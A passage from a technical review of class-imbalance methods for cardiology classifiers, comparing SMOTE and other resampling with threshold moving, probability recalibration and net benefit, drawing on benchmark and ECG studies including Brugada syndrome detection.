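In the worked example, the program trained on the original data gives a person with a score of 1.00 a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. If the developer keeps the original training data and lowers the threshold from 50% to 1%, the program flags the same people as one trained on balanced data. In general, a threshold equal to the prevalence in the original training data imitates full balancing.

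Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, prove a more general version of this result. When a clinic can follow up only a fixed share of the people tested, the classifier that finds the most patients always flags everyone whose likelihood ratio exceeds some threshold. They then show that the same rule would minimise total errors in a population with a different prevalence. For an ideal classifier, changing the mix of classes is therefore equivalent to moving the threshold.

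They also show that the default threshold can miss every rare case. In one of their examples, the rare class makes up 1% of the population and the common class has very long tails. A program that minimises total errors flags nobody until the distance between the peaks of the two distributions exceeds 8.7 standard deviations of the rare class. A program allowed to flag 2% of people finds some of the rare cases at any distance.

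Full balancing can flag more people than a clinic can follow up. Suppose a cardiologist can review 250 of the 10,000 ECGs in the worked example, but the balanced program flags 1,655. If the cardiologist picks 250 of these at random, about 13 will be from people with the condition. Raising the program's threshold to about 2.05 reduces the number of people flagged to 250, of whom 48 have the condition. Fraiman and Fraiman account for limited follow-up with a measure that multiplies sensitivity by the share of flags the clinic can process.

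Comparing programs at the same number of flags is also a simple way to test whether oversampling has improved the ranking. If it has, the oversampled program will find more patients in its top 250 than the original. If oversampling has only moved the operating point, both will find about the same number.

Real classifiers can depart from the ideal in either direction. Fraiman and Fraiman warn that SMOTE can distort the shape of the minority class, especially near its boundary. Moving the threshold leaves the trained classifier unchanged, and the developer can reverse it. But a classifier trained on few cases may fit a poor boundary, and a different mix of training data might improve it. On credit card data, Fraiman and Fraiman got better results by building the limit into training than by moving the threshold afterwards.

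### The benchmark of 636 comparisons

For their November 2026 survey, Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on 110 standard two-class datasets. They used six learners: a decision tree, nearest neighbours, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and gradient boosting. The last two combine many decision trees and are usually the strongest on tables of measurements. They ran five-fold cross-validation five times, applying SMOTE only to the training folds and using the same folds for every method. SMOTE could not run on four datasets because some of their training sets had five or fewer minority cases, too few to give each case five neighbours. That left 106 datasets, or 636 pairs of dataset and learner.

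| Measure | Pairs in which SMOTE did better |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| ROC-AUC | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | 34.3% |

SMOTE usually improved the measures that depend on the threshold, with a median gain of 0.056 in G-mean. It improved ROC-AUC about half the time, with a median gain of zero. PR-AUC, which gives most weight to the top of the ranking, was usually no better or slightly worse. Changing the operating point alone would produce a pattern close to this one. The 636 pairs are not fully independent, since the original 110 datasets come from only 36 sources.

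For the random forest and gradient boosting, Intharah and colleagues counted each source once and also tried a tuned threshold. They trained each model without resampling and picked the threshold with the highest G-mean on held-out parts of the training data. The tuned threshold had a G-mean about 0.04 higher than SMOTE with both learners. ROC-AUC did not differ, and PR-AUC was 0.006 higher with the random forest. The comparison somewhat favors the threshold, because it was tuned for G-mean and then evaluated on it, while SMOTE ran at its default settings. But a developer can tune a threshold for any measure with almost no extra work, so a clinic could use this advantage.

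SMOTE probably fell short of the best G-mean because flexible learners fit the training data closely. A forest can learn the small regions around the real and artificial cases almost perfectly and still give a score below 50% to a new patient who lies a little outside them.

In the benchmark, giving each minority case more weight in training worked as well for these two learners as adding artificial cases with SMOTE. The differences in G-mean, ROC-AUC, PR-AUC and the accuracy of the predicted probabilities were all too small to distinguish from chance.

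Intharah and colleagues tested five datasets with at least 100 measurements per record, closer to a raw ECG recording than most of the others. SMOTE improved G-mean in 24 of 30 pairs, ROC-AUC in 18 and PR-AUC in 9. In another run, on 42 tasks from 31 sources, the typical difference between SMOTE and no resampling was again zero, but results varied by dataset. With gradient boosting, SMOTE raised PR-AUC by more than 0.01 for 10 of the 30 sources on which it ran and lowered it by more than 0.01 for 5. SMOTE could therefore improve the ranking for a particular heart condition, but finding out would require a test on that condition.

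Most published studies cannot show whether oversampling improved how the classifier ranks cases or had the same effect as lowering the decision threshold. Of the 71 studies that Intharah and colleagues examined, three compared their method with moving the threshold and one compared it with plain class weights. The share that compared their method with no resampling fell from 86% before 2010 to 54% since 2021.

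### Evidence that oversampling can improve the ranking

The largest independent comparison of oversampling methods seems to contradict these results. In 2019, Kovács tested 85 methods on 104 datasets. Intharah and colleagues report that SMOTE raised the average ROC-AUC of a decision tree from 0.812 without oversampling to 0.881, and that of a support vector machine from 0.857 to 0.900. Nearest neighbours and a small neural network also improved. Moving a threshold cannot change ROC-AUC, so oversampling did improve how these learners ranked cases.

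This is probably because the learners were weaker. A single decision tree sorts people into a limited number of groups and gives everyone in a group the same score. If there are few minority cases, the tree may stop dividing the data early and leave patients and healthy people tied. Adding minority cases can make it keep dividing. A random forest averages hundreds of different trees, so it has far fewer ties for oversampling to break.

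Other studies support this reading. Elor and Averbuch-Elor found in 2022 that balancing helped weak learners but did not improve the predictions of strong ones. Sakho and colleagues compared ten strategies on 13 datasets. On most of them, leaving the data unbalanced was competitive when the learner was strong or well tuned. When they made the imbalance more extreme, one of their own modifications of SMOTE looked promising. Kovács's 2019 study did not test strong tree ensembles, class weights or a tuned threshold, so its results do not show that SMOTE would beat any of these.

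A second qualification comes from a 2026 benchmark in which Liu and Luo compared more than 40 methods on 57 datasets. No method was best overall, but resampling, including SMOTE, was more competitive when there were more than two classes. One possible reason is that a classifier with more than two classes has no single threshold to move. It usually reports the class with the highest score, so to get the same effect as moving a threshold, a developer has to adjust every class's score relative to the others. Balancing the training data makes all these adjustments at once. This matters in cardiology because many ECG programs choose among several diagnoses.

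### Heartbeats from new patients

Li and colleagues tested two simple remedies for class imbalance on an existing neural network that sorts heartbeats into four types. They used four ECG databases and kept training and test patients separate in each. Class-balanced sampling presented beats from rare classes more often during training, without creating artificial ones. A class-weighted loss penalized errors on rare classes more heavily.

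| Database | Macro F1: untreated | Macro F1: balanced sampling | Macro F1: weighted loss | Micro F1: untreated | Micro F1: balanced sampling | Micro F1: weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH Arrhythmia | 0.468 | 0.445 | 0.480 | 0.705 | 0.671 | 0.737 |
| INCART | 0.440 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
| MIT-BIH Supraventricular | 0.434 | 0.468 | 0.460 | 0.780 | 0.821 | 0.826 |
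| VitalDB | 0.507 | 0.490 | 0.522 | 0.811 | 0.785 | 0.815 |

Balanced sampling raised macro F1 on two databases and lowered it on the other two. According to the paper's text, it also lowered micro F1 on three of the four, but the published figures show a fall only on the two where macro F1 fell. The weighted loss raised both measures on all four databases.

Most of these differences are too small to support firm conclusions. The same untreated network has a macro F1 of 0.468 on the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia data in this comparison and 0.444 in the paper's main results, so repeated training can apparently change the score by as much as balanced sampling did. The network also performs far worse than the ideal program in the worked example. Its accuracy on the MIT-BIH data, which equals its micro F1 of 0.705, is well below the accuracy of calling every beat normal.

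Li and colleagues report a much larger effect for their own system, which reads ten-second stretches of ECG. They oversampled the rare beats by cutting extra stretches from the same recordings, so that each rare beat appeared at several positions. On the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia data, the extra stretches raised macro F1 from 0.426 to 0.593 and micro F1 from 0.912 to 0.950. The rise in micro F1 suggests that the improvement did not come only from labelling more beats as rare. The extra stretches contain real signal, including arrangements of neighbouring beats that might not otherwise have been in the training data. They also enlarge the training set, and the experiment does not separate the effect of more data from that of better balance. The system still classified most fusion beats as normal.

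Sundaramoorthy and Karunanidhi (2026), in *Explainable hybrid deep learning framework with Grad-CAM for heartbeat-level arrhythmia classification*, combined SMOTE with a cleaning step and reported a macro F1 of 95.75% on the same MIT-BIH database. They split the data by heartbeat, so the gap between their result and the 0.593 is weak evidence of SMOTE's effect.

### Alarms for ventricular tachycardia

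Ventricular tachycardia is a fast, dangerous heart rhythm that starts in the lower chambers. Bedside monitors sound an alarm for it, but most of these alarms are false. In *Role of a Deep‐Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model*, Khanolkar, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to tell true alarms from false ones, using ten seconds of ECG, pulse and blood pressure signals before each alarm. They had 5,037 alarms from 2,376 patients and assigned 70% of the patients to training, 15% to validation and 15% to testing.

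Their main network used a heavier penalty for missing a true alarm and the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the validation patients. They also compared SMOTE with focal loss, which gives more weight in training to examples the network classifies poorly. The table's error counts for those two methods are calculated from the published rates, assuming the test set was the same.

| | Heavier penalty | Focal loss | SMOTE |
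|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 77.5% | 96.0% | 92.5% |
| Specificity | 85.6% | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| ROC-AUC | 0.901 | 0.902 | 0.868 |
| True alarms missed, of 227 | 51 | 9 | 17 |
| False alarms accepted, of 536 | 77 | 222 | 260 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The network with the highest F1 misses the most true alarms. The first two networks rank the alarms almost equally well, but one misses 51 true alarms and the other misses 9. The threshold probably accounts for most of that difference, though Khanolkar and colleagues do not state which threshold they used for focal loss or SMOTE.

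SMOTE had lower sensitivity, specificity and ROC-AUC than focal loss, so a different threshold would not explain its worse performance. One plausible cause is that raw signals, here with 10,000 readings per example, are hard to interpolate when their beats do not line up. But the study has no result for the same network without any correction, so it cannot show whether SMOTE was better or worse than doing nothing.

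### Fetal heart recordings

The fetal heart data allow a direct comparison between resampling and no resampling. Doctors monitor a fetus with cardiotocography, which records its heart rate and the mother's contractions. Hawrami, Cengiz and Dünder (2026), in *Addressing Class Imbalance in Fetal Health Classification*, used a public set of 2,126 recordings, each reduced to 21 measurements. Obstetricians had labelled 1,655 of them normal, 295 suspect and 176 pathological. The researchers put 70% of the recordings in the training set and 30% in the test set, with the same class mix in both, and resampled only the training data. They split the data by recording and do not mention whether any woman contributed more than one.

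They trained seven kinds of classifier with and without SMOTE. The counts below are calculated from the published sensitivities, which imply 86 suspect and 47 pathological recordings in the test set.

| Classifier | Suspect found: original → SMOTE | Pathological found: original → SMOTE | Macro F1: original → SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 58 → 67 | 27 → 30 | 0.755 → 0.762 |
| Random forest | 67 → 73 | 43 → 43 | 0.900 → 0.897 |
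| Linear discriminant analysis | 49 → 79 | 33 → 35 | 0.763 → 0.735 |
| Nearest neighbours | 60 → 71 | 38 → 38 | 0.835 → 0.851 |
| Support vector machine | 60 → 74 | 30 → 37 | 0.784 → 0.786 |
| Logistic regression | 57 → 73 | 33 → 37 | 0.770 → 0.777 |
| Neural network | 63 → 71 | 40 → 42 | 0.856 → 0.856 |

With SMOTE, every classifier found more suspect recordings and none found fewer pathological ones. Yet macro F1 rose for only five classifiers, by at most 0.017, and fell for two. It fell most for linear discriminant analysis, which had the largest gain in suspect recordings found, at 30. The extra false alarms reduced its precision for that class from 65% to 46%, which lowered its F1.

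The ranking changed little for most classifiers. The random forest had a ROC-AUC of 0.989 with and without SMOTE, and the neural network went from 0.981 to 0.979. The exceptions were two of the simpler methods, naive Bayes (0.926 to 0.942) and nearest neighbours (0.870 to 0.899). Ties may again partly explain the change for nearest neighbours, since a classifier that uses at most 11 neighbours can give only a few different scores.

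Hawrami and colleagues nevertheless conclude that every classifier had its best balanced accuracy when trained on the original data. Their balanced accuracy figures appear to be mislabelled, because they match the precision averaged over the three classes, which oversampling would be expected to lower. For the random forest without resampling, the published "balanced accuracy" is 0.912, which is the average of the three precisions, while the three sensitivities average 0.889. Recalculated as the average sensitivity, balanced accuracy rises with SMOTE for all seven classifiers, from 0.742 to 0.825 for linear discriminant analysis. The study did not test whether classifiers trained on the original data would have found the same recordings with a lower threshold.

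## Correcting probabilities and setting the threshold

Oversampling changes the probabilities a program gives, whereas lowering the threshold does not. A program trained on balanced data can give a patient an 80% probability of a rare heart condition when the true figure is below 1%. This matters only when the number is used as a probability, but doctors usually read it that way, and a threshold that weighs the harm of missed diagnoses against that of false alarms requires accurate probabilities.

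### The odds correction

In training data with equal classes, the odds before the test are 1, so the odds that the program learns are simply the likelihood ratio. To get a patient's odds in a clinic, one multiplies the likelihood ratio by the odds before the test there, which are prevalence / (1 − prevalence):

true odds = model odds × prevalence / (1 − prevalence)

Suppose the program gives a patient an 80% probability of having the condition, and 0.2% of the population has it, as with Brugada syndrome in the Riyadh survey.

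1. The model odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.
2. The odds before the test are 0.002 / 0.998 = 0.0020.
3. The true odds are 4 × 0.0020 = 0.0080.
4. The true probability is 0.0080 / 1.0080, or about 0.8%.

The 80% probability would be correct if half the population had the condition. In the real population, this patient is about four times as likely as average to have it, which may justify a second look at the tracing but is far from enough for a diagnosis.

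The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking or the ROC-AUC. If the rare class makes up a share *s* of the resampled data instead of half, the developer also multiplies the odds by (1 − *s*)/*s*. Class weights affect the odds in a similar way to resampling. To read the scores of Altman's main detectors as risks, a developer would first have to divide the odds by about 465, the relative weight of each WPW recording in training.

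The formula holds only if each class looks the same in the training data as in the clinic. Random copying and random removal meet this condition on average, because they change the number of cases in each class but not what those cases look like. In 2024, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues proposed a correction for these two methods in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* and tested it in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. Models trained on resampled data gave very poor probabilities. The correction generally improved them, and the models still ranked patients just as well.

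SMOTE distorts the minority class, so the likelihood ratio is off by different amounts for different patients, and no single factor can correct it. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) proves that random removal preserves the likelihood ratio on average, while SMOTE does so only as the number of real cases approaches infinity.

### How large the error is

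Criticism of oversampling on these grounds dates largely from *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, a 2022 simulation study by van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues. They created data for 24 scenarios, with 3 to 24 measurements per patient, 2,500 or 5,000 patients in training, and a condition affecting 1%, 10% or 30% of patients. In each scenario, they repeated the training 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 new patients. They trained two forms of logistic regression on the original data and on data resampled in one of three ways: randomly removing patients without the condition, randomly copying patients with it, or applying SMOTE. Resampling never raised the median ROC-AUC.

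The main measure of error in the probabilities was the calibration intercept, which is the amount one has to add to the natural logarithm of the predicted odds to make the predictions match the outcomes on average. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means the model overstates risk. If balancing has the effect described by the formula, the intercept should be the natural logarithm of prevalence / (1 − prevalence), which is −4.6 at a prevalence of 1%, −2.2 at 10% and −0.8 at 30%. The median intercepts after resampling were −4.5 or lower at 1%, −2.1 or lower at 10% and −0.7 or lower at 30%. At 1%, the predicted odds were therefore about 100 times too high.

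The same thing happened with real patients. The models used three measurements to predict whether a tumour was malignant in 3,369 premenopausal women, about 20% of whom had a malignant one. ROC-AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with every method. The intercepts were 0.05 and 0.06 for the models without resampling and between −1.32 and −1.50 for those with it.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and eight types of model. They asked the developers of several published models to retrain them with only the class mix changed, and always tested on data with the original mix. The median change in ROC-AUC was −0.002 with random copying, −0.004 with random removal and −0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened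 and 0 if not), so lower is better. It rose by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method.

Two of the ten datasets concern the heart, and their results differ enough to need separate treatment.

- **Coronary artery disease.** Of 4,407 patients with new chest pain, 11.1% had a seriously narrowed artery. SMOTE left the ROC-AUC of a logistic regression at 0.76, but the Brier score went from 0.089 to 0.198 and the intercept from 0.05 to −2.05. A patient with a true risk of 10% would have been told about 46%. Giving every patient the average risk would have produced a Brier score of about 0.099, half that of the SMOTE model.
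- **Cardiovascular death in people with prediabetes.** Among 5,636 trial participants, about 3% died of cardiovascular disease. SMOTE lowered ROC-AUC from 0.73 to 0.62, yet the Brier score improved from 0.201 to 0.176.

The improvement in the second case is not good evidence for SMOTE. Predicting the average risk for every patient would have produced a Brier score of about 0.03, so both models were very poor. The "original" model already had an intercept of −3.30, close to what balancing the classes would cause at this prevalence. Its developers may have balanced the classes another way, perhaps with weights, although Andersen and colleagues describe it as trained on the original data.

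### When the formula corrects too much

The results of Andersen and colleagues also show how well the formula suits each method. The table compares the intercept expected from the prevalence with the measured intercepts.

| Task and model | Expected | Random removal | Random copying | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
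| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, boosted trees | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

Random removal comes close to the expected value in all three rows, but SMOTE does so only with logistic regression. Boosted trees can probably fit the small regions around copied or artificial cases so closely that most new patients' scores rise much less than expected. The formula would then correct an error that is mostly absent, so in the intensive care example, a patient with a true risk of 10% would get a "corrected" risk below 1%, which is a more dangerous mistake than the original overstatement.

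Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found something similar with random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets. Applying the formula after SMOTE raised the calibration error from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu attributes this to SMOTE's distortion of the minority class, but overcorrection probably contributed too.

In that study, SMOTE raised the average calibration error across all datasets only slightly, from 0.052 without resampling to 0.061, while random removal raised it to 0.186. In the benchmark by Intharah and colleagues, the Brier scores of strong tree ensembles were only 0.002 to 0.003 better without SMOTE. So SMOTE harms the probability estimates of boosted trees less than the studies of logistic regression suggest.

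A small average error can still be serious when the condition is rare. Liu's measure sorts patients into ten bands by predicted probability and averages the gap between prediction and outcome across the bands, weighted by the number of patients in each. If 0.2% of people have a condition and a program gives everyone a probability of 1%, this error is only 0.008, but the predicted risk is five times the true risk.

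### Recalibration on real patients

The alternative to the formula is to learn the correction from patients whom the developer did not use for training and did not resample. There are three common versions:

- Intercept-only recalibration multiplies everyone's odds by one number, chosen so that the average predicted risk matches the share of patients who have the condition.
- Platt scaling also stretches or shrinks the differences between patients.
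- Isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls as the score rises.

Intercept-only recalibration, the simplest version, worked fairly well for a complication of Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels that mostly affects young children. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a program, trained with oversampling, that predicts which children will develop large coronary artery aneurysms. Only 0.054 cases occurred for each one predicted, so the program overstated the risk about 18-fold. Recalibration brought this ratio to 1.00 and lowered the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.022. The program still overstated the risk for the children it ranked highest, and the confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.50 to 2.00, so the corrected risks could be wrong by a factor of two on average.

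In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) simulated 18 scenarios with 2,000 datasets each. They combined six learning algorithms with five ways of treating the data, one of which was to leave the data unchanged. At both prevalences below 50%, nearly all the models trained on balanced data overestimated risk. The exception was a random forest with random oversampling, but it also overestimated risk when the researchers repeated the comparison with data from real intensive care patients.

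Intercept-only recalibration removed the average overstatement but could not correct the calibration slope. Multiplying differences in predicted log-odds by this slope gives the true differences. It should be 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme. The table shows the medians for a prevalence of 2%, with eight measurements and about 36 cases in each training set.

| Learner | ROC-AUC: original → SMOTE | Calibration slope: original → SMOTE |
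|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.90 → 0.62 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 → 0.80 | 1.41 → 0.16 |
| Random forest | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.63 → 0.48 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.82 → 0.78 | 0.84 → 0.22 |

With a calibration slope of 0.22, two patients whose predicted odds differ a hundredfold have actual odds that differ only about threefold. Changing the intercept multiplies both patients' predicted odds by the same factor, so the predictions still differ a hundredfold. Carriero and colleagues fitted the new intercept on the same patients they tested it on, which should have made recalibration look better than it is.

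SMOTE improved the ranking of the support vector machine and the random forest in this scenario, but only to 0.80. Plain logistic regression on the original data reached 0.84. After recalibration, a few models trained with random removal or copying gave slightly better probabilities than the same models trained on the original data.

Platt scaling can correct the slope, so these results are evidence against recalibrating only the intercept, not against recalibration in general. In Liu's study, Platt scaling after SMOTE lowered the average calibration error from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.025. Both errors are lower than the 0.052 without resampling, but Liu did not recalibrate the models trained without resampling, and doing so might have worked just as well.

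Setting data aside for recalibration also leaves fewer cases for training. Liu set aside 30% of the training data, and average ROC-AUC fell from 0.867 with SMOTE alone to 0.848 with Platt scaling. The original models had averaged 0.850, so SMOTE's gain in ranking had disappeared. With 80 patients who have a rare condition, setting aside 30% would leave 56 for training and 24 for recalibration. A developer can avoid this loss by recalibrating on the cross-validation predictions, in which each patient gets a score from a model trained on other patients. With so few cases, isotonic regression is likely to fit chance patterns, so Platt scaling, which estimates only two numbers, is safer.

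### A threshold from the harm of each error

Once the probabilities are reliable, the threshold follows from how bad each kind of error is. Let *B* be the harm of a missed case, counting only harm that a diagnosis could have prevented, and *H* the harm of a false alarm, including the cost and risk of follow-up tests. For a patient with probability *p*, clearing the patient has an expected harm of *p* × *B*, and flagging the patient has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*. Flagging is better when the first is larger, so the threshold *t* is the probability at which they are equal:

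t / (1 − t) = H / B, or t = H / (H + B)

The threshold is 10% if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues likewise interpret a 10% threshold as accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each patient who needs treatment.

Full balancing moves the default threshold to a true risk equal to the prevalence. This treats a missed case as 499 times as bad as a false alarm at a prevalence of 0.2%, and as 4,999 times as bad at 1 in 5,000. A cardiologist might accept such a ratio for a condition that can stop the heart, but it comes from the condition's rarity, not from anyone's view of the harm. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) criticises advocates of SMOTE and similar methods on related grounds, saying they offer no analysis of why imbalance is a problem or how reweighting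 the data would help.

A developer who wants to flag patients at a true risk of 1% can also convert that threshold to the balanced program's scale. At a prevalence of 0.2%, the converted odds are (1/99) / (0.002/0.998), or about 5, so the program should flag scores above 83%. This conversion depends on the same assumptions as the odds correction.

### Net benefit

Net benefit uses the same ratio of harms to score a program on a test set of *n* people:

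net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Net benefit counts the patients found and subtracts the false alarms, weighting each false alarm by its harm relative to a missed case. In *Decision curve analysis revisited*, Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) trace the idea to utility theory.

The table uses the formula to calculate the net benefit per 10,000 ECGs, in units of one patient found, for the two hypothetical programs from the discussion of F1. The sensitive program finds 40 of the 50 patients and raises 200 false alarms, while the strict one finds 20 and raises 5.

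| | Threshold 2% (a missed case is 49 times as bad) | Threshold 10% (9 times as bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive program | 40 − 200/49 = 35.9 | 40 − 200/9 = 17.8 |
| Strict program | 20 − 5/49 = 19.9 | 20 − 5/9 = 19.4 |
| Flag everyone | −153 | −1,056 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 |

The sensitive program is much better if a missed case is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and slightly worse if it is nine times as bad. The two programs are equally good at a threshold of about 9.3%. The strict program had the better F1 regardless of the condition, but here the choice depends on how much worse a doctor judges a missed case to be than a false alarm, and others can dispute that judgement.

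A program is better than flagging nobody only if its positive predictive value is higher than the threshold. The Brugada model of Saleh and colleagues has a predictive value of about 0.7% at a prevalence of 1 in 5,000, so it would be worth using in screening only if missing a patient were more than 140 times as bad as a false alarm. Net benefit, like predictive value, changes with prevalence, so a developer whose test set contains extra cases has to recalculate both for the prevalence in the clinic.

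Researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, as a decision curve. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes the usual plot, which also has lines for flagging everyone and flagging nobody. At each threshold, the program flags the people whose predicted risk is above it, so overstated risks lower the curve. After recalibration, the Kawasaki program had a higher net benefit than flagging everyone or flagging nobody at thresholds from 1% to 28%.

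In the tumour study, the models trained on resampled data had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above, so using them would have been worse than referring nobody. This happened because balancing inflated the predicted risks. About 19% of the training patients had a malignant tumour, so under the odds correction, a predicted risk of 30% after balancing corresponds to a true risk of about 9%. A surgeon who meant to refer women with a risk of at least 30% would have referred many with a risk of 10% or 20%.

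Intharah and colleagues describe a 2026 preprint with similar evidence from a much larger group of patients. Roesler and colleagues used national surgical data on more than 1.8 million people and found that the model trained on the natural class mix had the highest net benefit. This is one of the few comparisons based on the consequences of decisions, but it applies assumed harms to past records rather than measuring how patients fared when their doctors used each model.

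### Does a program that only sorts patients need probabilities?

Some researchers reply that calibration matters little if a model only has to separate high-risk from low-risk patients. *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance* presents a case study in which resampling raised recall for every algorithm and ROC-AUC for most of them, but the models overstated the number of positives. It concludes that such models can still be clinically useful because they discriminate well.

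Probabilities distorted by oversampling can be left uncorrected only in narrow settings. If a cardiologist reviews the 250 highest-ranked ECGs out of every 10,000, only the order matters, and multiplying everyone's odds by 99 doesn't change it. Correction is also unnecessary if the developer picks a cut-off on validation patients and the program is only ever used on the same kind of patients.

Probabilities are needed again when the cut-off comes from outside the program. Suppose a hospital offers a follow-up test to anyone with a risk above 1%. A doctor who applies that cut-off directly to the scores of a program trained on balanced data will flag almost everyone, because at a prevalence of 0.2%, a score of 1% corresponds to a true risk of about 0.002%. Even a cut-off chosen to give a certain sensitivity trades missed cases against false alarms, and without probabilities it is hard to see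 that trade-off for a patient who falls just below the cut-off.

A cut-off can also become wrong when the prevalence changes. Suppose a specialist clinic, where one patient in four has Brugada syndrome, wants to follow up everyone with a risk of at least 5%. The odds before the test are 1 to 3, so it should flag any tracing with a likelihood ratio above 0.16. In an emergency department with a prevalence of 0.2%, the same 5% threshold requires a likelihood ratio above 26. A program that kept the clinic's cut-off there would send many healthy people for follow-up. With calibrated probabilities, the emergency department can adjust the odds for its own prevalence, provided that tracings from people with the syndrome look alike in both places, and so do tracings from people without it. Without calibrated probabilities, it would have to choose a new cut-off from local cases, which may be scarce,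 since the Riyadh survey found only two among 1,000 patients.

Patients and doctors also ask how likely the diagnosis is. A person flagged for possible Brugada syndrome may have to decide whether to have a test that uses a drug to provoke the ECG pattern. The test carries some risk, so the decision is different if the probability of disease is 0.8% than if it is 80%. Even if a clinic shows only "high risk" instead of the score, the patient will want to know what that means, and the doctor can answer only with a probability that someone has checked against real outcomes.

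## Testing on other hospitals and on look-alike conditions

The odds correction assumes that each class looks the same in the clinic as in the training data. Differences in recording machines, electrode positions or patients can break this assumption. External validation checks it by testing the finished classifier on patients from a hospital or population that was not used to build it. Intharah and colleagues found in their audit that few developers who use SMOTE do this.

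Saleh and colleagues ran part of such a test in their Brugada study. They tried their programs on new patients from the training hospital, then on ECGs from another hospital that looked like those of Brugada syndrome. SMOTE had little effect on the results for the new patients, but a very large and erratic effect on those for the look-alikes.

### The internal test

Saleh and colleagues took one ECG from each of 704 patients at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai: 176 with Brugada syndrome, 176 with right bundle branch block and 352 with normal ECGs. To imitate the shortage of data in rare diseases, they trained on only a quarter of the patients, 44 with Brugada syndrome and 132 without, and tested on the other 132 Brugada patients and 396 others. They split the data by patient and applied SMOTE only to the training set, where it raised the number of Brugada beats from 594 to 1,772, about as many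 as there were from the other patients.

| Basic model, internal test | Without SMOTE | With SMOTE |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.762 | 0.789 |
| Specificity | 0.979 | 0.968 |
| F1 | 0.837 | 0.840 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| Average precision | 0.931 | 0.930 |

The scores appear to be calculated per heartbeat, not per patient. If the same rates held for patients, the program with SMOTE would find about 104 of the 132 Brugada patients instead of 101, and raise 13 false alarms instead of 8. The ranking hardly changed, so a slightly lower threshold would probably have had the same effect. SMOTE raised F1 by only 0.003, while the standard deviation of F1 across the folds in cross-validation without SMOTE was 0.092, about 30 times as large.

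This was a weak test of SMOTE because the imbalance was mild, with only three other patients for each one with Brugada syndrome. When Saleh and colleagues trained on four fifths of the patients instead, SMOTE raised the number of Brugada beats from 1,989 to 5,653, but again gave no consistent benefit.

### What pretraining achieved

Pretraining, which means training a network on a larger dataset before training it on the rare condition, improved results more than SMOTE in the internal test. Saleh and colleagues first trained a network to tell right bundle branch block from normal ECGs, using 19,472 recordings from the same hospital. They then froze most of the network and trained only its last layers on the small Brugada dataset. Accuracy rose from 92.2% to 95.4%, sensitivity from 0.762 to 0.857 and specificity from 0.979 to 0.989, and F1 reached 0.908. Pretraining on the five diagnostic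 groups in PTB-XL helped much less, with an accuracy of 92.4%.

Saleh and colleagues calculate that among 1,000 patients referred with suspected Brugada syndrome, 250 of whom have it, the better program would reduce missed diagnoses from about 60 to 36.

Their confidence interval for the gain in accuracy, 2.7 to 3.8 percentage points, is too narrow because they calculated it by resampling individual beats, although each patient supplied about 13 beats that resemble each other. In the worst case, if all of a patient's beats gave the same result, the interval would be three to four times as wide, or roughly 1 to 5 points. That would still be a gain, and cross-validation also favoured this program.

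They also tried two methods that need no diagnostic labels, SimCLR and MoCo-V2. Both make altered versions of an ECG, for example by adding noise or a drifting baseline, and train the network to match versions of the same original. SimCLR with 717 recordings from Brugada patients in London gave the best result, with an accuracy of 93.2% and a sensitivity of 0.815. MoCo-V2 mostly did slightly worse than no pretraining.

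Pretraining gave almost no advantage when there were more Brugada patients to train on. The basic model already had a ROC-AUC close to 1 when trained on four fifths of the data. Some of the gain in the small-data test may also have come from learning the characteristics of Zhongshan Hospital's recordings, since the most useful pretraining data came from there.

### 611 ECGs that resemble Brugada syndrome

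The look-alike ECGs came from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. There were 200 with right bundle branch block, 200 with early repolarisation (a raised ST segment that is usually harmless), 200 from heart attacks affecting the front of the heart and 11 from people with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. None came from Brugada patients, so every positive result was a false alarm.

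The table sets the results beside the internal scores. Each cell gives the value without SMOTE and then with it.

| Pretraining | Internal sensitivity | Internal specificity | False alarms among 611 look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.762 → 0.789 | 0.979 → 0.968 | 157 → 187 |
| PTB-XL, with labels | 0.770 → 0.793 | 0.979 → 0.985 | 362 → 45 |
| Zhongshan, with labels | 0.857 → 0.881 | 0.989 → 0.983 | 122 → 418 |
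| PTB-XL, SimCLR | 0.822 → 0.791 | 0.964 → 0.963 | 30 → 23 |
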